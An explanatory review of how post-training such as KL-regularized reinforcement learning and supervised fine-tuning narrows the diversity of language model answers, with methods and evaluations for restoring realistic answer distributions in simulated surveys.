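A model trained only to maximise its reward can drift into strange text that happens to score well. Developers therefore often subtract a penalty for moving away from the model they started with:

objective = average reward − β × KL divergence from the trained model to the starting model

Here β is the weight of the penalty, and the KL divergence uses natural logarithms. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, start from a known result about the model that maximises this objective:

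new probability = starting probability × e^(reward / β) ÷ Z

Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1.

An example with two answers shows where the exponential comes from. Suppose the starting model gives each answer half the time, and their rewards are 0.6 and 0.5. Moving a little probability to the better answer gains 0.1 in reward per unit moved. It also raises the penalty for departing from the starting model by β × ln(odds) per unit, where the odds are the better answer's probability divided by the other's. This increase is zero when the answers are equally likely and grows as the better answer becomes more likely. The best model balances the two, so β × ln(odds) = 0.1 and the odds are e^(0.1/β).

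| Penalty weight β | Better answer | Other answer | Average reward | Variance of the reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 50% | 0.550 | 0.0025 |
| 0.1 | 73% | 27% | 0.573 | 0.0020 |
| 0.05 | 88% | 12% | 0.588 | 0.0010 |
| 0.02 | 99.3% | 0.7% | 0.599 | 0.0001 |

GX-Chen and colleagues describe 0.001 as a commonly used weight. At that weight, a gap of 0.1 makes the better answer more than 10^43 times as likely as the other, so the model effectively never gives the other answer.

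Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, point out that training can amplify a small majority in pooled ratings into a strong preference for the majority view. Reward models usually set the gap in reward between two answers to the logarithm of the odds that a rater prefers one to the other. If 55% of raters prefer the first answer, the gap is ln(55/45), or about 0.2. Suppose the model initially gives each answer half the time. If the penalty for departing from that initial model has a weight of 1, the trained model would give the first answer 55% of the time, matching the raters' split. If the weight is 0.05, it would give the first answer 98% of the time.

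The last two columns of the table are connected. If we call 1/β the pressure of training, then at every point:

gain in average reward per unit of pressure = variance of the reward

A small increase in optimization pressure raises or lowers each answer's probability in proportion to how far its reward is above or below the average. The average reward therefore rises by the average of (reward − average reward) × reward, which is the variance of the reward. Training can improve the average only while the model still gives answers with different rewards, and it uses up that variation as it proceeds. It needn't use up variation that doesn't affect reward. If two opposite opinions earn the same reward, their relative shares stay the same under this formula.

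### Why the target has a single peak

GX-Chen and colleagues argue that even perfect training would often remove variety from a model's answers. With common settings, the target distribution has a single peak, meaning that nearly all the probability belongs to one kind of answer.

Unequal rewards produce a single peak through the exponential, but equal rewards can also produce one because they preserve any imbalance in the starting model. In training on maths problems, right answers typically earn 1 and wrong answers 0. Suppose the starting model solves a problem by a familiar method 30% of the time and by a rare one 2% of the time, and fails otherwise. As the failures disappear, the two methods rise to about 94% and 6%. The ratio between them stays at 15 to 1 whatever the penalty weight, so relaxing the penalty can't help the rare method catch up.

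Two answers can become equally likely if the rarer one has a higher reward, but only at one exact weight. In one of GX-Chen and colleagues' simulations, a familiar answer had a reward of 0.75 and a better answer had a reward of 1, but the better answer was initially about 6.7 times less likely. By their formula, the two are equally likely at a weight of 0.13. At 0.5, the familiar answer would be four times as likely, and at 0.05, the better one would be 22 times as likely. With dozens of good answers, generally no single weight will make them all equally likely.

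Other researchers blame the direction of the KL divergence used as a penalty in training. In the standard direction, an answer that the model has dropped adds nothing to the penalty, while in the other it makes the penalty infinite. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) attributes the loss of variety to the standard direction, and *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does the same for models that can't match their target exactly. GX-Chen and colleagues argue, however, that the usual intuition about the two directions holds only for models too simple to fit the target. In their simulations, a penalty in either direction could produce a distribution with one peak or several, depending on the penalty's weight, the rewards and the starting probabilities.

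The two sides disagree partly about what to explain, since one describes the target and the other describes how an imperfect model approaches it. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the narrowing to maximizing average reward, which the penalty counteracts. That fits the table above, where a heavier penalty always leaves more of the original spread.

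### Traits correlated with the reward

Training also changes attributes that nobody meant to reward. The argument about the variance works for any attribute:

change in an attribute's average per unit of pressure = covariance between the attribute and the reward

If confident answers are right more often than hesitant ones, rewarding right answers will make the model sound more confident, even on questions where it is wrong. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) show more generally, in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, that any training step changes an attribute's average by the covariance between the attribute and the factor by which the step multiplies each answer's probability. This is the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how natural selection changes the average of a trait.

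To test this, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small model, on four-option arithmetic questions that came with a hint, such as "Another person suggested D." The reward depended only on whether the answer was right. The hint was right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the run, and one set of runs had no hints. The researchers then gave the trained models wrong hints and checked whether changing the hint changed the answer.

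Models trained with hints that were right at least half the time ended up following almost every wrong hint. In the other runs, wrong hints had almost no effect by the end. With four options, a random hint is right 25% of the time, so models learned to follow hints only in runs where agreeing with the hint was correlated with being right. The Price equation accounted for the total change in each condition to within 0.033, on a measure that equals 1 if the model always follows the hint.

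In a second experiment, the same researchers tracked 15 internal features of a 2-billion-parameter model while it learned to solve maths word problems. Features associated with right answers before training generally became more active, and those associated with wrong answers became less active. The predicted and measured changes at each step correlated at 0.98. The equation doesn't forecast a whole training run, though, because the covariance must be remeasured after every step.

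Both experiments measured averages, but the same reasoning applies to spread:

change in an attribute's variance per unit of pressure = covariance between the reward and the squared distance from the attribute's average

An attribute's spread therefore begins to narrow when answers near its average get higher rewards than answers far from it. Suppose a model starts with the same shares as the divided public in the opening table. Raters slightly prefer moderate answers, so a 3 gets a reward of 0.2, a 2 or a 4 gets 0.1, and a 1 or a 5 gets 0. With a penalty weight of 0.05, the shares become 2%, 6%, 84%, 6% and 2%. The mean is still 3, but the SD falls from 1.61 to 0.55, almost as low as the narrow model's. If raters preferred extreme answers instead, the same training would widen the spread.

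### One target answer per question

Supervised fine-tuning also narrows the distribution, though it uses no reward. For each question, the training minimises −ln(probability of the example answer). This loss is 0.69 if the model gives the example answer a probability of 50%, 0.01 at 99% and zero at 100%. As Dierking and colleagues note, a model free to choose any probabilities does best by giving the example answer a probability of 100%. Any probability it gives to other answers increases the loss, even if many reasonable people would give those answers.

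Supervised fine-tuning narrows the distribution when its data has only one answer per question, because the model has no other answers to cover. The loss itself doesn't cause the narrowing. If the data contained 100 people's answers to each question, the model would get the lowest average loss by matching the share of people who gave each answer. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes supervised fine-tuning as a method that tends to spread probability over all the main kinds of answer in its data.

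A model trained on one example answer per question could still learn some of the spread, as Tao and colleagues' classifiers did, if each answer came from a randomly chosen person and the model learned from many similar questions without memorising individual answers. But example answers for assistants often come from writers following the same guidelines, or from a few other AI models, so answers to different questions also resemble one another.

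### Where Olmo 3 lost its variety

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) followed these losses through the training of a real model, the 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3. Olmo 3 is a family of open models whose developers released copies saved after each stage of training. The study used 13 of these copies: the base model and 12 others from three lines of training.

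- **Think** reasons before it answers. It learned from about 2.3 million example answers written by two other models, then from preference pairs, then by reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.
- **Instruct** answers directly. It began as a copy of Think after the first stage, then learned from about 2.2 million examples with a wider range of sources. Preference training and the same kind of reinforcement learning followed.
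- **RL-Zero** skips the first two stages and applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model. It has six versions, with different rewards or lengths of training.

Each copy wrote 16 answers to every prompt in 15 sets of tasks, which covered summaries, programming, reasoning, instructions, stories and contested values. The researchers removed any reasoning and measured the average semantic distance between the final answers. The table shows the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity, averaged over the 15 tasks:

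| Line | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Diversity retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | Skipped | Skipped | −7 | 93% |

Instruct's first figure reflects two rounds of fine-tuning. The first, which produced Think, used examples from two models and removed 62% of the variety, a loss Instruct inherited. The second used examples from several models and typically restored 40% of what was missing. The researchers caution that retraining any narrow model might restore some variety, whatever the data.

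Preference training reduced diversity only slightly in Think, probably because little remained by that stage. The reduction was much larger in Instruct, which still had some diversity left. Reinforcement learning had a small average effect in both model lines but a large effect on some tasks. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the drop in Instruct equalled 37% of the base model's diversity.

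Some of the largest losses of diversity were on contested questions. The Think and Instruct lines each kept 22% of the base model's diversity on conversations from PRISM, a dataset about values and controversial topics. For stories, the effective number of different answers out of 16 fell from 6.9 to 2.6 in both lines, even though the stories' vocabulary became more varied. An AI judge still preferred these stories to the base model's 97% of the time.

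RL-Zero's 93% looks much better, but this training also improved the model less. The judge rated its stories about as good as the base model's. RL-Zero solved 50–61% of the GSM8K problems, compared with 56% for the base model, 80% for Instruct and 93% for Think. Part of its variety therefore consisted of wrong answers.

### Fewer mistakes or fewer good answers

Post-training can reduce diversity by removing wrong answers, which is an improvement, so Karouzos and colleagues also measured diversity among right answers only, on tasks where a program can check the result. On GSM8K, the average distance between answers fell from 0.172 in the base model to 0.051 in Think. Among right answers, it fell from 0.135 to 0.050. The right answers also became more alike, so removing mistakes explains only part of the lost diversity.

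The researchers estimate that narrowing among right answers made up 57–64% of the loss on maths and 83% on IFEval, which tests whether models follow precise instructions. On programming problems, it made up 38% of the loss on MBPP and less than 10% on HumanEval. These shares are uncertain. The average distances the researchers published for MBPP imply about 65% for Think instead of 38%, perhaps because different models solved different problems. A measure that compares the structure of correct programs also fell on MBPP, from 0.93 in the base model to 0.59 in Think.

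Under the reward formula, right answers with equal rewards should keep their relative shares, so the formula doesn't predict this narrowing. *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) offers an explanation based on how training works in practice. A model learns only from the answers it writes. If it tries a problem eight times, a right method with a probability of 30% has a 94% chance of appearing at least once, while one with a probability of 2% has only a 15% chance. Training reinforces the more likely method more often, and each reinforcement is also larger, so the rare method gradually becomes less likely although it is equally correct.

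This narrowing matters to anyone who asks a model several times and takes the most common answer. On GSM8K, voting among 16 answers raised the base model's accuracy from 56% to 80%, but raised Think's only from 93.0% to 93.4%. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe a related paradox in which reinforcement learning with checkable answers improves accuracy on a single attempt but often lowers the chance of at least one right answer in several attempts.

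Opinions can't be marked right or wrong, so this method can't divide the loss of variety on contested questions into good and bad parts. The estimate of the overall loss is still fairly reliable because every copy ran at the same temperature, 0.6. The base model's answers were about 14% more varied at its own recommended settings, so the comparison slightly understates the loss.

Karouzos and colleagues also conclude that the loss of variety is in the trained model itself, not caused by reasoning before answering, because preventing Think from reasoning did not restore variety on most tasks. On the three sets of summaries, however, doing so roughly doubled the diversity of the finished model's answers. The judge rated those answers much worse, so some of the extra variety probably came from poor summaries.

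### Training towards one side

A model with a narrow default might still give other answers when asked to. Dierking and colleagues tested whether one-sided training damages that ability as well. They used multiple-choice questions about everyday decisions, each with two reasonable actions that express opposite sides of one of six cultural value dimensions, such as individualism versus collectivism.

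The researchers fine-tuned copies of three models, GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4, towards one side of one dimension at a time. Training towards both sides of all six dimensions gave 12 runs per model. They also tried preference training on GPT-4.1 mini and reinforcement learning on Llama 3.1. They set aside all questions about work and family, plus a third of the rest, and used these to test three things as training went on:

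- **Default:** which action the model chooses when the prompt mentions no values.
- **Steerability:** whether it chooses the individualist action when told to put individual choice first, and the collectivist action when told the opposite.
- **Recognition:** whether it can identify which action expresses each side.

A question counted as steerable or recognised only if the model was right about both sides, so a model that always gave the trained side's answer would score zero rather than 50%.

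Under supervised fine-tuning, the models chose the trained side on nearly all test questions after a small fraction of the first pass through the data. This happened whichever side was trained, even where a model had initially leaned the other way, and extended to questions about work and family. The training used only multiple-choice questions, but the models' free-text answers also moved to the trained side.

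Steerability started high and declined as training continued. When steering failed, the model gave the trained side's answer no matter which side the prompt requested. Preference training and reinforcement learning had the same effect, and for a given number of steps, steerability fell further when the penalty for moving away from the starting model was weaker. The decline came later in free text, where some copies that no longer picked the other side's action could still argue for it.

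A model might fail to follow an instruction because it can't tell which action fits or because it overrides the request. Recognition fell at about the same rate as steerability, and steering rarely worked on questions where recognition failed. Cases where a model recognised the right action but didn't choose it were less common, which suggests that most failures occurred because the model couldn't tell which action fit.

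The researchers then briefly trained the final Llama 3.1 copies, whose recognition and steerability were both near zero, on recognition questions alone. Both scores rose above 90%, while the default largely stayed on the trained side. Recovery after so little training suggests that the model had not lost its knowledge of the other side. It may have learned to give one kind of answer to any question in that format. The recognition and steering prompts had similar wording, so some of the recovery could come from practice on a closely related task.

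For simulated respondents, losing steerability would be worse than a narrow default. A model that had lost it would give the individualist answer even when assigned a persona who puts family and community first, so adding more personas or improving their mix would not restore the spread. The experiment shows what strong pressure on one value can do, but it does not measure how much steerability today's assistants have lost. Ordinary post-training combines many aims and is rarely this one-sided. Grief-Albert and colleagues' post-trained models still responded to descriptions of groups, and even exaggerated the differences between groups.

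### Competing explanations

Both empirical studies attribute a large role in narrowing to the training data. Dierking and colleagues got similar results from three training methods given the same one-sided signal, while Olmo 3 narrowed at different stages when the same three methods used different data. Karouzos and colleagues think the data determine when a model narrows but the algorithm determines how narrow it finally becomes, because Olmo 3's Think and Instruct lines ended at similar levels. This is weak evidence for a limit set by the algorithm, because Instruct started as a copy of Think and the two lines shared many of their preference prompts and the same reinforcement learning method.

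The algorithm must still matter, since under the reward formula a slight preference can become near-certainty. But Olmo 3's reinforcement learning had no KL penalty, so neither the penalty nor its direction can explain the diversity lost in that stage, and the formula, which assumes a penalty, doesn't strictly apply there. The type of reward also affected diversity. Among the RL-Zero models, those rewarded for working code kept 88% of the base model's diversity, compared with 99% for the one rewarded for following instructions.

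Another possibility is that post-training teaches the model to speak as one character, a helpful assistant, while a base model can continue a text in the voice of almost anyone. This would explain why assistants have such uniform opinions and manners. It would also fit RL-Zero's variety, because RL-Zero never learned from examples of an assistant's answers. But if this were the whole explanation, giving the model other characters should restore a realistic spread, and Jang and colleagues' GPT-4o personas were often just as narrow. A shared character also seems unlikely to make right answers to maths problems more alike.

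Base models already produce some answers more often than others, and training can amplify these tendencies. The formula multiplies the starting probabilities, so when rewards are equal, the most common answer before training remains the most common afterwards. These tendencies matter less when the reward clearly favours one side, since Dierking and colleagues could move defaults in either direction. They probably matter most when raters have no preference, such as between two equally good metaphors.

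These explanations are compatible, and none of the experiments fully separates them. Hu and colleagues' finding that instruction tuning hurts predictions most on questions where people disagree fits several of the explanations. A cleaner test would train copies of one base model with the same method on the same questions, using one writer's answers for some copies and many people's answers for others. Repeating this with a second training method would show how much of the narrowing comes from the data and how much from the method.

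## Methods for restoring spread and what they cost

Developers can try to restore lost spread by changing how the model's answers are sampled, changing the prompt, training the model further, or combining its answers afterwards. Changing the sampling or the prompt takes the fewest resources, but leaves the model itself as narrow as before.

### Temperature and prompts

Raising the temperature makes unlikely answers more common, but it can't change their order. Suppose people choose B most often, while a model strongly favours A:

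| | A | B | C | Total variation distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 20% | 50% | 30% | 0 |
| Model, temperature 1 | 80% | 15% | 5% | 0.60 |
| Model, temperature 2 | 59% | 26% | 15% | 0.39 |
| Model, temperature 10 | 38% | 32% | 29% | 0.18 |

The distance never falls below 0.17, the figure for an even split, because A stays ahead of B at every temperature.

Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, tested how much adjusting temperature alone brings a model's answers closer to human ones, using OpinionQA and a Llama model with only 1 billion parameters. The average Wasserstein distance from the human answers was 0.22 without correction and 0.17 with the single temperature that worked best on the training questions. Choosing the best temperature for each question lowered it to 0.11, but this requires already having the human answers.

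In longer texts, high temperatures also damage the writing. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, asked a preference-trained model for two-sentence stories about a doctor and a relative. At the normal temperature, the doctor often had the same name across stories. At 1.4, the stories varied more, but many contained strings of characters that aren't words. The temperature applies to every token, so small risks add up. If each token has a 1% chance of being nonsense, a 200-token story has an 87% chance of containing at least one nonsense token.

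A prompt can instead ask for several answers with a probability for each, a technique called verbalized sampling. *Sample What You Say* tested it on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small model, with 100 probability distributions. The median excess distance (the part above the sampling floor) fell only from 0.589 to 0.518. The model's stated probabilities were about as wrong as its draws. Larger models often state shares much more accurately, so the technique may work better with them.

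### Training on survey shares

Fine-tuning can change the order of the answers as well as their spread. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025) built a fine-tuning dataset called SubPOP in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*. Its training set has 3,229 questions from Pew's surveys of Americans, with the share of each answer in 22 groups, such as Southerners, Republicans and people with low incomes. Another 133 questions, from the General Social Survey, are reserved for testing.

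For each question and group, the training minimises the KL divergence from people to the model, which heavily penalises missing answers. The table shows average Wasserstein distances on questions outside the training data:

| | Llama 2 7B, OpinionQA | Llama 3 70B, OpinionQA | Llama 2 7B, General Social Survey | Llama 3 70B, General Social Survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform guess | 0.178 | 0.178 | 0.208 | 0.208 |
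| Best prompt | 0.173 | 0.138 | 0.206 | 0.160 |
| Fine-tuned | 0.106 | 0.094 | 0.121 | 0.096 |
| Resampled human answers | 0.031 | 0.031 | 0.033 | 0.033 |

For the larger model, fine-tuning closed 41% of the gap between the best prompt and the resampled human answers on OpinionQA, and 50% on the General Social Survey. If the two studies scale the distance in the same way, comparing Jo's result with the uniform guess suggests that the best single temperature may have done little more than flatten the answers.

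The gain came mainly from training on whole distributions. When Suh and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on only the most common answer to each question, its distance on OpinionQA was 0.163, barely better than prompting. This supports the view that training on one answer per question is a cause of narrowing.

The fine-tuned model also improved on groups missing from its training data. SubPOP's training data includes no age groups, but for these the model still closed about 45% of the gap to the resampled human answers, compared with 47% for groups it had trained on. More data should help further, but with diminishing returns. Training on a quarter of the dataset produced about three-quarters of the improvement, and the researchers estimate that lowering the distance for Mistral 7B from 0.096 to 0.07 would take a dataset 25 times as large.

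Fine-tuning generalized less well when it started from a chat model instead of a base model. Before fine-tuning, the chat version of Llama 2 7B had a distance of 0.308 on OpinionQA, much worse than a uniform guess. Fine-tuning lowered this to 0.109, almost the same as for the base model. On the General Social Survey, the fine-tuned chat model had a distance of 0.148 and the fine-tuned base model 0.121, a difference that testing only on OpinionQA's Pew questions would have missed.

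Jo also fine-tuned the small Llama model on OpinionQA. The average distance fell from 0.22 to 0.12 on the training questions and 0.13 on new ones. When Jo trained on one topic at a time, the fit on other topics improved in all but one combination. The fit on questions about trust in institutions improved most after training on politics or COVID-19, so the benefit seems to depend on how closely the topics are related.

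Open-ended answers were harder to match. Jo trained another copy of the model on *Family Feud*, a game show in which contestants guess how 100 people answered questions such as what people read besides books (49 said magazines and 43 said newspapers). The average total variation distance on new questions fell only from about 0.74 to 0.67. The share of questions for which the model produced none of the answers people gave fell from 30% to about 20%.

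This training also damaged the model's writing. The fine-tuned model cut off about a third of its short stories and consistently left out the punchlines of jokes, probably because it had learned to stop after a few words. But its jokes had more varied set-ups than before, so a test of variety alone could have shown an improvement.

### Rewarding the right frequencies

Reinforcement learning usually scores one answer at a time, but no single answer can show whether a model's answers have the right distribution. If 30% of people support a policy, "support" and "oppose" are both acceptable answers, but a model can still give them at the wrong frequencies. *Sample What You Say* presents a way to reward the right frequencies.

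Like larger models, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct was better at describing distributions than at sampling from them. It correctly identified the type and parameters of a distribution described in a prompt at least 90% of the time for five common types. But for a coin with a 0.005 chance of heads, it gave heads a probability of 0.678.

The researchers used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common training method in which the model writes a group of answers to the same prompt and training compares each answer's reward with the group's average. The obvious reward, a score for how well the whole group matches the target, doesn't work here because every answer gets the same score. If that score is 0.8, the average is also 0.8, so every difference is zero and the model learns nothing.

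The researchers also tried comparing the scores of four groups of 64 answers. On most of the training distributions, the median distance was no lower after training than before. Every answer in a high-scoring group still got the same credit, including answers that were already too common.

Their solution gives each answer its own reward:

reward = 2 × (target probability of the answer − its share among the group's other answers)

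Suppose a coin should land on heads 25% of the time, and a group of five answers has three heads and two tails:

| Answer | Target | Share among the other four | Reward | Reward minus group average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the three heads | 0.25 | 2 of 4, or 0.50 | −0.5 | −0.6 |
| Each of the two tails | 0.75 | 1 of 4, or 0.25 | +1.0 | +0.9 |

Training correctly makes tails more likely. The answer being scored is left out when calculating its share because including it would make it look too common. For example, if an answer with a target of 5% appeared once in a group of five, including it would give it a share of 20% and a penalty. Its share among the other four answers is zero, so it gets a positive reward. Subtracting the group average still pushes the model slightly towards fewer different answers, but with groups of 64, the shift in total variation distance is at most 0.016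 if the model can fit any distribution.

The size of the reward matters for rare answers. A version of the reward that recorded only whether an answer was too common or too rare worked about as well on most distributions but failed on those with many rare outcomes, where the median distance was 0.60, compared with 0.10 for the full reward. With groups of 64, the simpler version would keep encouraging an answer whose target probability is 0.1% until its actual probability reached about 1.1%.

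The next table compares methods on 100 distributions of types that the training did not include. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and IFEval tests instruction-following:

| Method | Median excess distance | MMLU | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.589 | 58.4% | 51.2% |
| Verbalized sampling | 0.518 | 58.4% | 51.2% |
| Best temperature for each distribution | 0.478 | 58.4% | 51.2% |
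| Fine-tuning on the target probabilities | 0.406 | 48.2% | 28.1% |
| Reward for each answer | 0.376 | 58.3% | 52.8% |

Fine-tuning on the probabilities fitted the training distributions better than the reward did, but it greatly reduced the model's general ability. The reward avoided this loss, but it removed only 36% of the excess distance on unfamiliar types, compared with 79% on most of the training distributions. The trained model also still handled rare outcomes poorly. For the coin with a 0.005 chance of heads, it gave heads a probability of 0.041, about eight times too high.

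The method worked better on opinions. The researchers trained the model on GlobalOpinionQA prompts that stated each country's answer shares, along with prompts about drawing coloured balls from an urn. This removed 80–92% of the excess distance on new prompts of both kinds, and 61–72% on an unfamiliar task about which books different groups prefer. The model's MMLU score fell by 2.1 points. When the prompts no longer stated the shares or proportions, training still removed 56–69%, so the model had not simply learned to copy percentages from the prompt. But all these tasks had at most six answers, and the researchers have not yet applied the method to free text.

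### Keeping a chosen mix of views

Developers may want to reward a model for one quality without losing its range of views on other subjects. Training usually penalizes a model for moving away from its starting version. Dierking and colleagues propose adding a second penalty that limits how far the mix of views in the model's answers moves from a target the developer chooses.

In theory, the best model under this objective changes only how often each view appears. Among answers that express the same view, the relative frequencies are the same as under ordinary reward training. For each view:

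new share ∝ (share under ordinary training)^(1 − a) × (target share)^a

Here a is the new penalty's share of the two penalties' total weight. Suppose ordinary training would produce one view 98% of the time, and the target is an even split. With equal weights, a is 0.5 and the odds of that view fall from 49:1 to 7:1, so it still appears 88% of the time. With a at 0.9, it appears 60% of the time.

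The practical version, stance-distribution matching, uses another language model to place each answer on a seven-point scale between two opposing values, and gives extra reward to answers at points that are too rare. In two runs with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the researchers rewarded one cultural value and set a target mix for another. The share of answers on the rewarded side rose from 43% to 97% in one run and from 82% to 91% in the other. The KL divergence between the model's mix and the target fell from 0.58 to 0.24 and from 1.12 to 0.67.

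The targets were artificial, so these runs show that developers can partly control the mix, not that the model became more like a human population. The second run improved mainly because the model gave fewer neutral answers, which the target excluded.

The method also has a serious limitation for simulated surveys because it pools the answers to all relevant questions. A model could match an even target with no spread on any single question by always taking the individualist side on half the questions and the collectivist side on the other half. Dierking and colleagues consider the pooled target more natural for a chatbot, since users don't need to get a different view each time they repeat a request. But a simulated public has to match people's answers on each question.

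Slocum and colleagues take another approach, which doesn't need a target mix. They split the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model into two parts:

objective = average reward + α × entropy − β × cross-entropy with the starting model

The entropy term rewards variety, and the cross-entropy term penalises text that was unlikely under the starting model. In ordinary training, the two weights are equal. Suppose 80% of raters prefer one answer, 20% prefer the other, and the starting model favours neither. With β at 0.1, the formula gives:

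| Weight on variety (α) | Share of the majority's answer |
|---|---|
| 0.1 (ordinary training) | 99.9999% |
| 0.5 | 94% |
| 1 | 80% |

α works like a temperature for whole answers instead of single tokens, so raising it can add variety without putting nonsense in the middle of a sentence. The researchers tested every pairing of three quality measures with three diversity measures. Their method gave a better trade-off than raising the temperature in all nine pairings, and in six it also beat every other sampling method they tried.

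Quality still falls if α is too high, and the best results came from values well below the one that matches the raters' split. This may be because much of the disagreement in preference data is noise. Raters disagreed 37% of the time in the researchers' main dataset, and matching that split could teach the model to reproduce careless ratings. Even a perfect match with the raters wouldn't guarantee a realistic spread of answers, because the share of people who prefer one reply to another can be quite different from the share who would give that reply themselves.

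The extra variety helps most when a user can make many attempts. On hard school maths problems, with 128 attempts each, the method solved 10% more than ordinary preference training. On easy and medium problems, ordinary training did best.

### Combining and correcting answers

Some methods leave the model unchanged and build a distribution from many of its answers. *Demographic Pluralism* does this without opinion data. For each question and country, a model chooses relevant attributes from a list that includes age, gender, education, religion and ethnicity. The method divides the population into groups by combinations of these attributes and writes several perspectives for each group. The model gives an answer distribution for each perspective, and the method averages these distributions within each group and then across groups.

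On GlobalOpinionQA and a set of health and environment questions drawn from it, the average Jensen-Shannon distance was 8.4–26.4% lower than for Modular Pluralism, an earlier method that combines models trained on text from different communities. However, Modular Pluralism is a fairly weak baseline. When Suh and colleagues tested it on OpinionQA, its Wasserstein distance was 0.285, worse than the 0.178 for a uniform guess.

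In a test with Qwen2.5-7B, using several perspectives per group lowered the distance for whole countries from 0.314 to 0.211, and for groups within them from 0.381 to 0.267. But the researchers read the answer probabilities at a temperature of 0.1, which narrows the spread of each perspective's answers. A 60/40 split at a temperature of 1 becomes about 98/2. Some of the benefit of averaging across perspectives may therefore come from offsetting this narrowing, and a comparison at a temperature of 1 would be fairer.

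Another result suggests that the simulated answers within each group are also inaccurate. Weighting every group equally worked slightly better than weighting groups by their estimated size, because the simulated answers were less accurate for the larger groups. If each group's answers were right, correct population weights should work best. The estimated sizes are also rough, because the method multiplies the shares for each attribute as if attributes such as education and age were unrelated.

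The main advantage of Demographic Pluralism is that it works where nobody has run a survey. It did better than models that others had fine-tuned on part of GlobalOpinionQA for three of the four underlying models. Fine-tuning the fourth, Mistral 7B, gave the best result overall, scoring 0.217 compared with 0.292 for Demographic Pluralism (lower is better).

If researchers can run a small pilot survey, they can use it to correct the model's answers. Jiang and Liu (2026), in *LLM human response alignment via multi-sample debiasing*, leave the language model unchanged and train a small separate model to predict human answers from several of the language model's answers to the same question. The method also works with commercial models whose internals are private. It reduced prediction error by up to 58% for population averages and up to 71% for individuals.

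However, a correction can reduce error without getting the spread right. This one minimises squared error, and the best prediction under that measure is the average answer among people described by the same information. Even an ideal correction would therefore remove the differences among those people. Jiang and Liu also report that the correction matches the human distributions better than rival corrections do, which is more relevant evidence.

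A pilot survey's own answer shares also provide a demanding baseline, because researchers could use them instead of the model. Huang, Li and Shao (2025), in *Distribution Shift Alignment Helps LLMs Simulate Survey Response Distributions*, tested this on 20 questions from each of five large surveys, treating a small random sample as the pilot and the full survey as the truth. The pilot's shares had an average Wasserstein distance of 0.135 from the full results. Ordinary fine-tuning on the pilot gave distances of 0.119 to 0.139 with three models, so the language model added little.

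Huang and colleagues did better by training the model on differences between groups. They pooled many pairs of groups that differ in only one attribute, such as rural versus urban, to estimate how answers shift when that attribute changes. They then used the shift to improve the estimates for small groups. This lowered the distance to 0.103–0.113. Matching that accuracy with human answers alone would take two to three times as many answers.

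The method assumes that an attribute has the same effect on people regardless of their other attributes. If moving to a city changed young people's views but not older people's, the training would tend to reduce that difference. Evaluators should therefore check combinations of attributes separately, even if the overall distance improves.

### Testing whether a repair is genuine

Questions chosen at random from the polls used for training are a weak test of a method for restoring spread, because the training data will contain many similar questions. A stronger test uses another organisation's survey, groups that were missing from training, or both. It should compare the method with the usual baselines, the best single temperature and, if there is a pilot survey, the pilot's answer shares.

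Evaluators also need to check that the model responds to the group named in the prompt, since its answers could move closer to every group's without becoming specific to any of them. Suh and colleagues tested this by naming the wrong group in the prompt. After fine-tuning, the fit worsened as the named group's level of education moved further from the real group's, as it does among people. The model without fine-tuning did not show this pattern. *Population Fidelity* (2026) separately measures how accurate a model's answers are for each group, how much they vary between groups and which groups resemble one another. It found that models rarely reproduce the resemblances between groups, even though their answers are usually close to the centre of human opinion.

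With individual records, evaluators can also check whether the links between answers to different questions are right and whether the right people give the high and low answers. These checks need separate scores because a repair can improve one property and damage another. The fine-tuned digital twins that Ahn and colleagues examined gained spread but lost much of their information about individuals.

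Scoring a method separately on questions where people mostly agree shows whether it has simply widened every prediction. Suppose people split 50/50 on three-quarters of questions and 95/5 on the rest, and a model always predicts 95/5. Its average total variation distance is 0.34. If a repair makes it predict 75/25 every time, the average falls to 0.24, but the distance on the questions with broad agreement rises from 0 to 0.20. In a version of this test, Demographic Pluralism had a lower distance than its baselines both on questions where one answer had over 60% support and on the others.

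Rare answers still need a separate check. For the coin with a 0.005 chance of heads, the trained model's probability of 0.041 is about eight times too high, but the total variation distance is only 0.036. Evaluators should compare the model's share with the human share for all answers that, say, fewer than 5% of people give. They should also confirm that the training hasn't brought back harmful advice or wrong answers to factual questions.

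Finally, the model should still be able to do other tasks, and one benchmark isn't enough to establish that. Jo's model trained on OpinionQA did worse on MMLU, but its free-text answers changed little. The model trained on *Family Feud* answers did better on MMLU but could no longer complete jokes.
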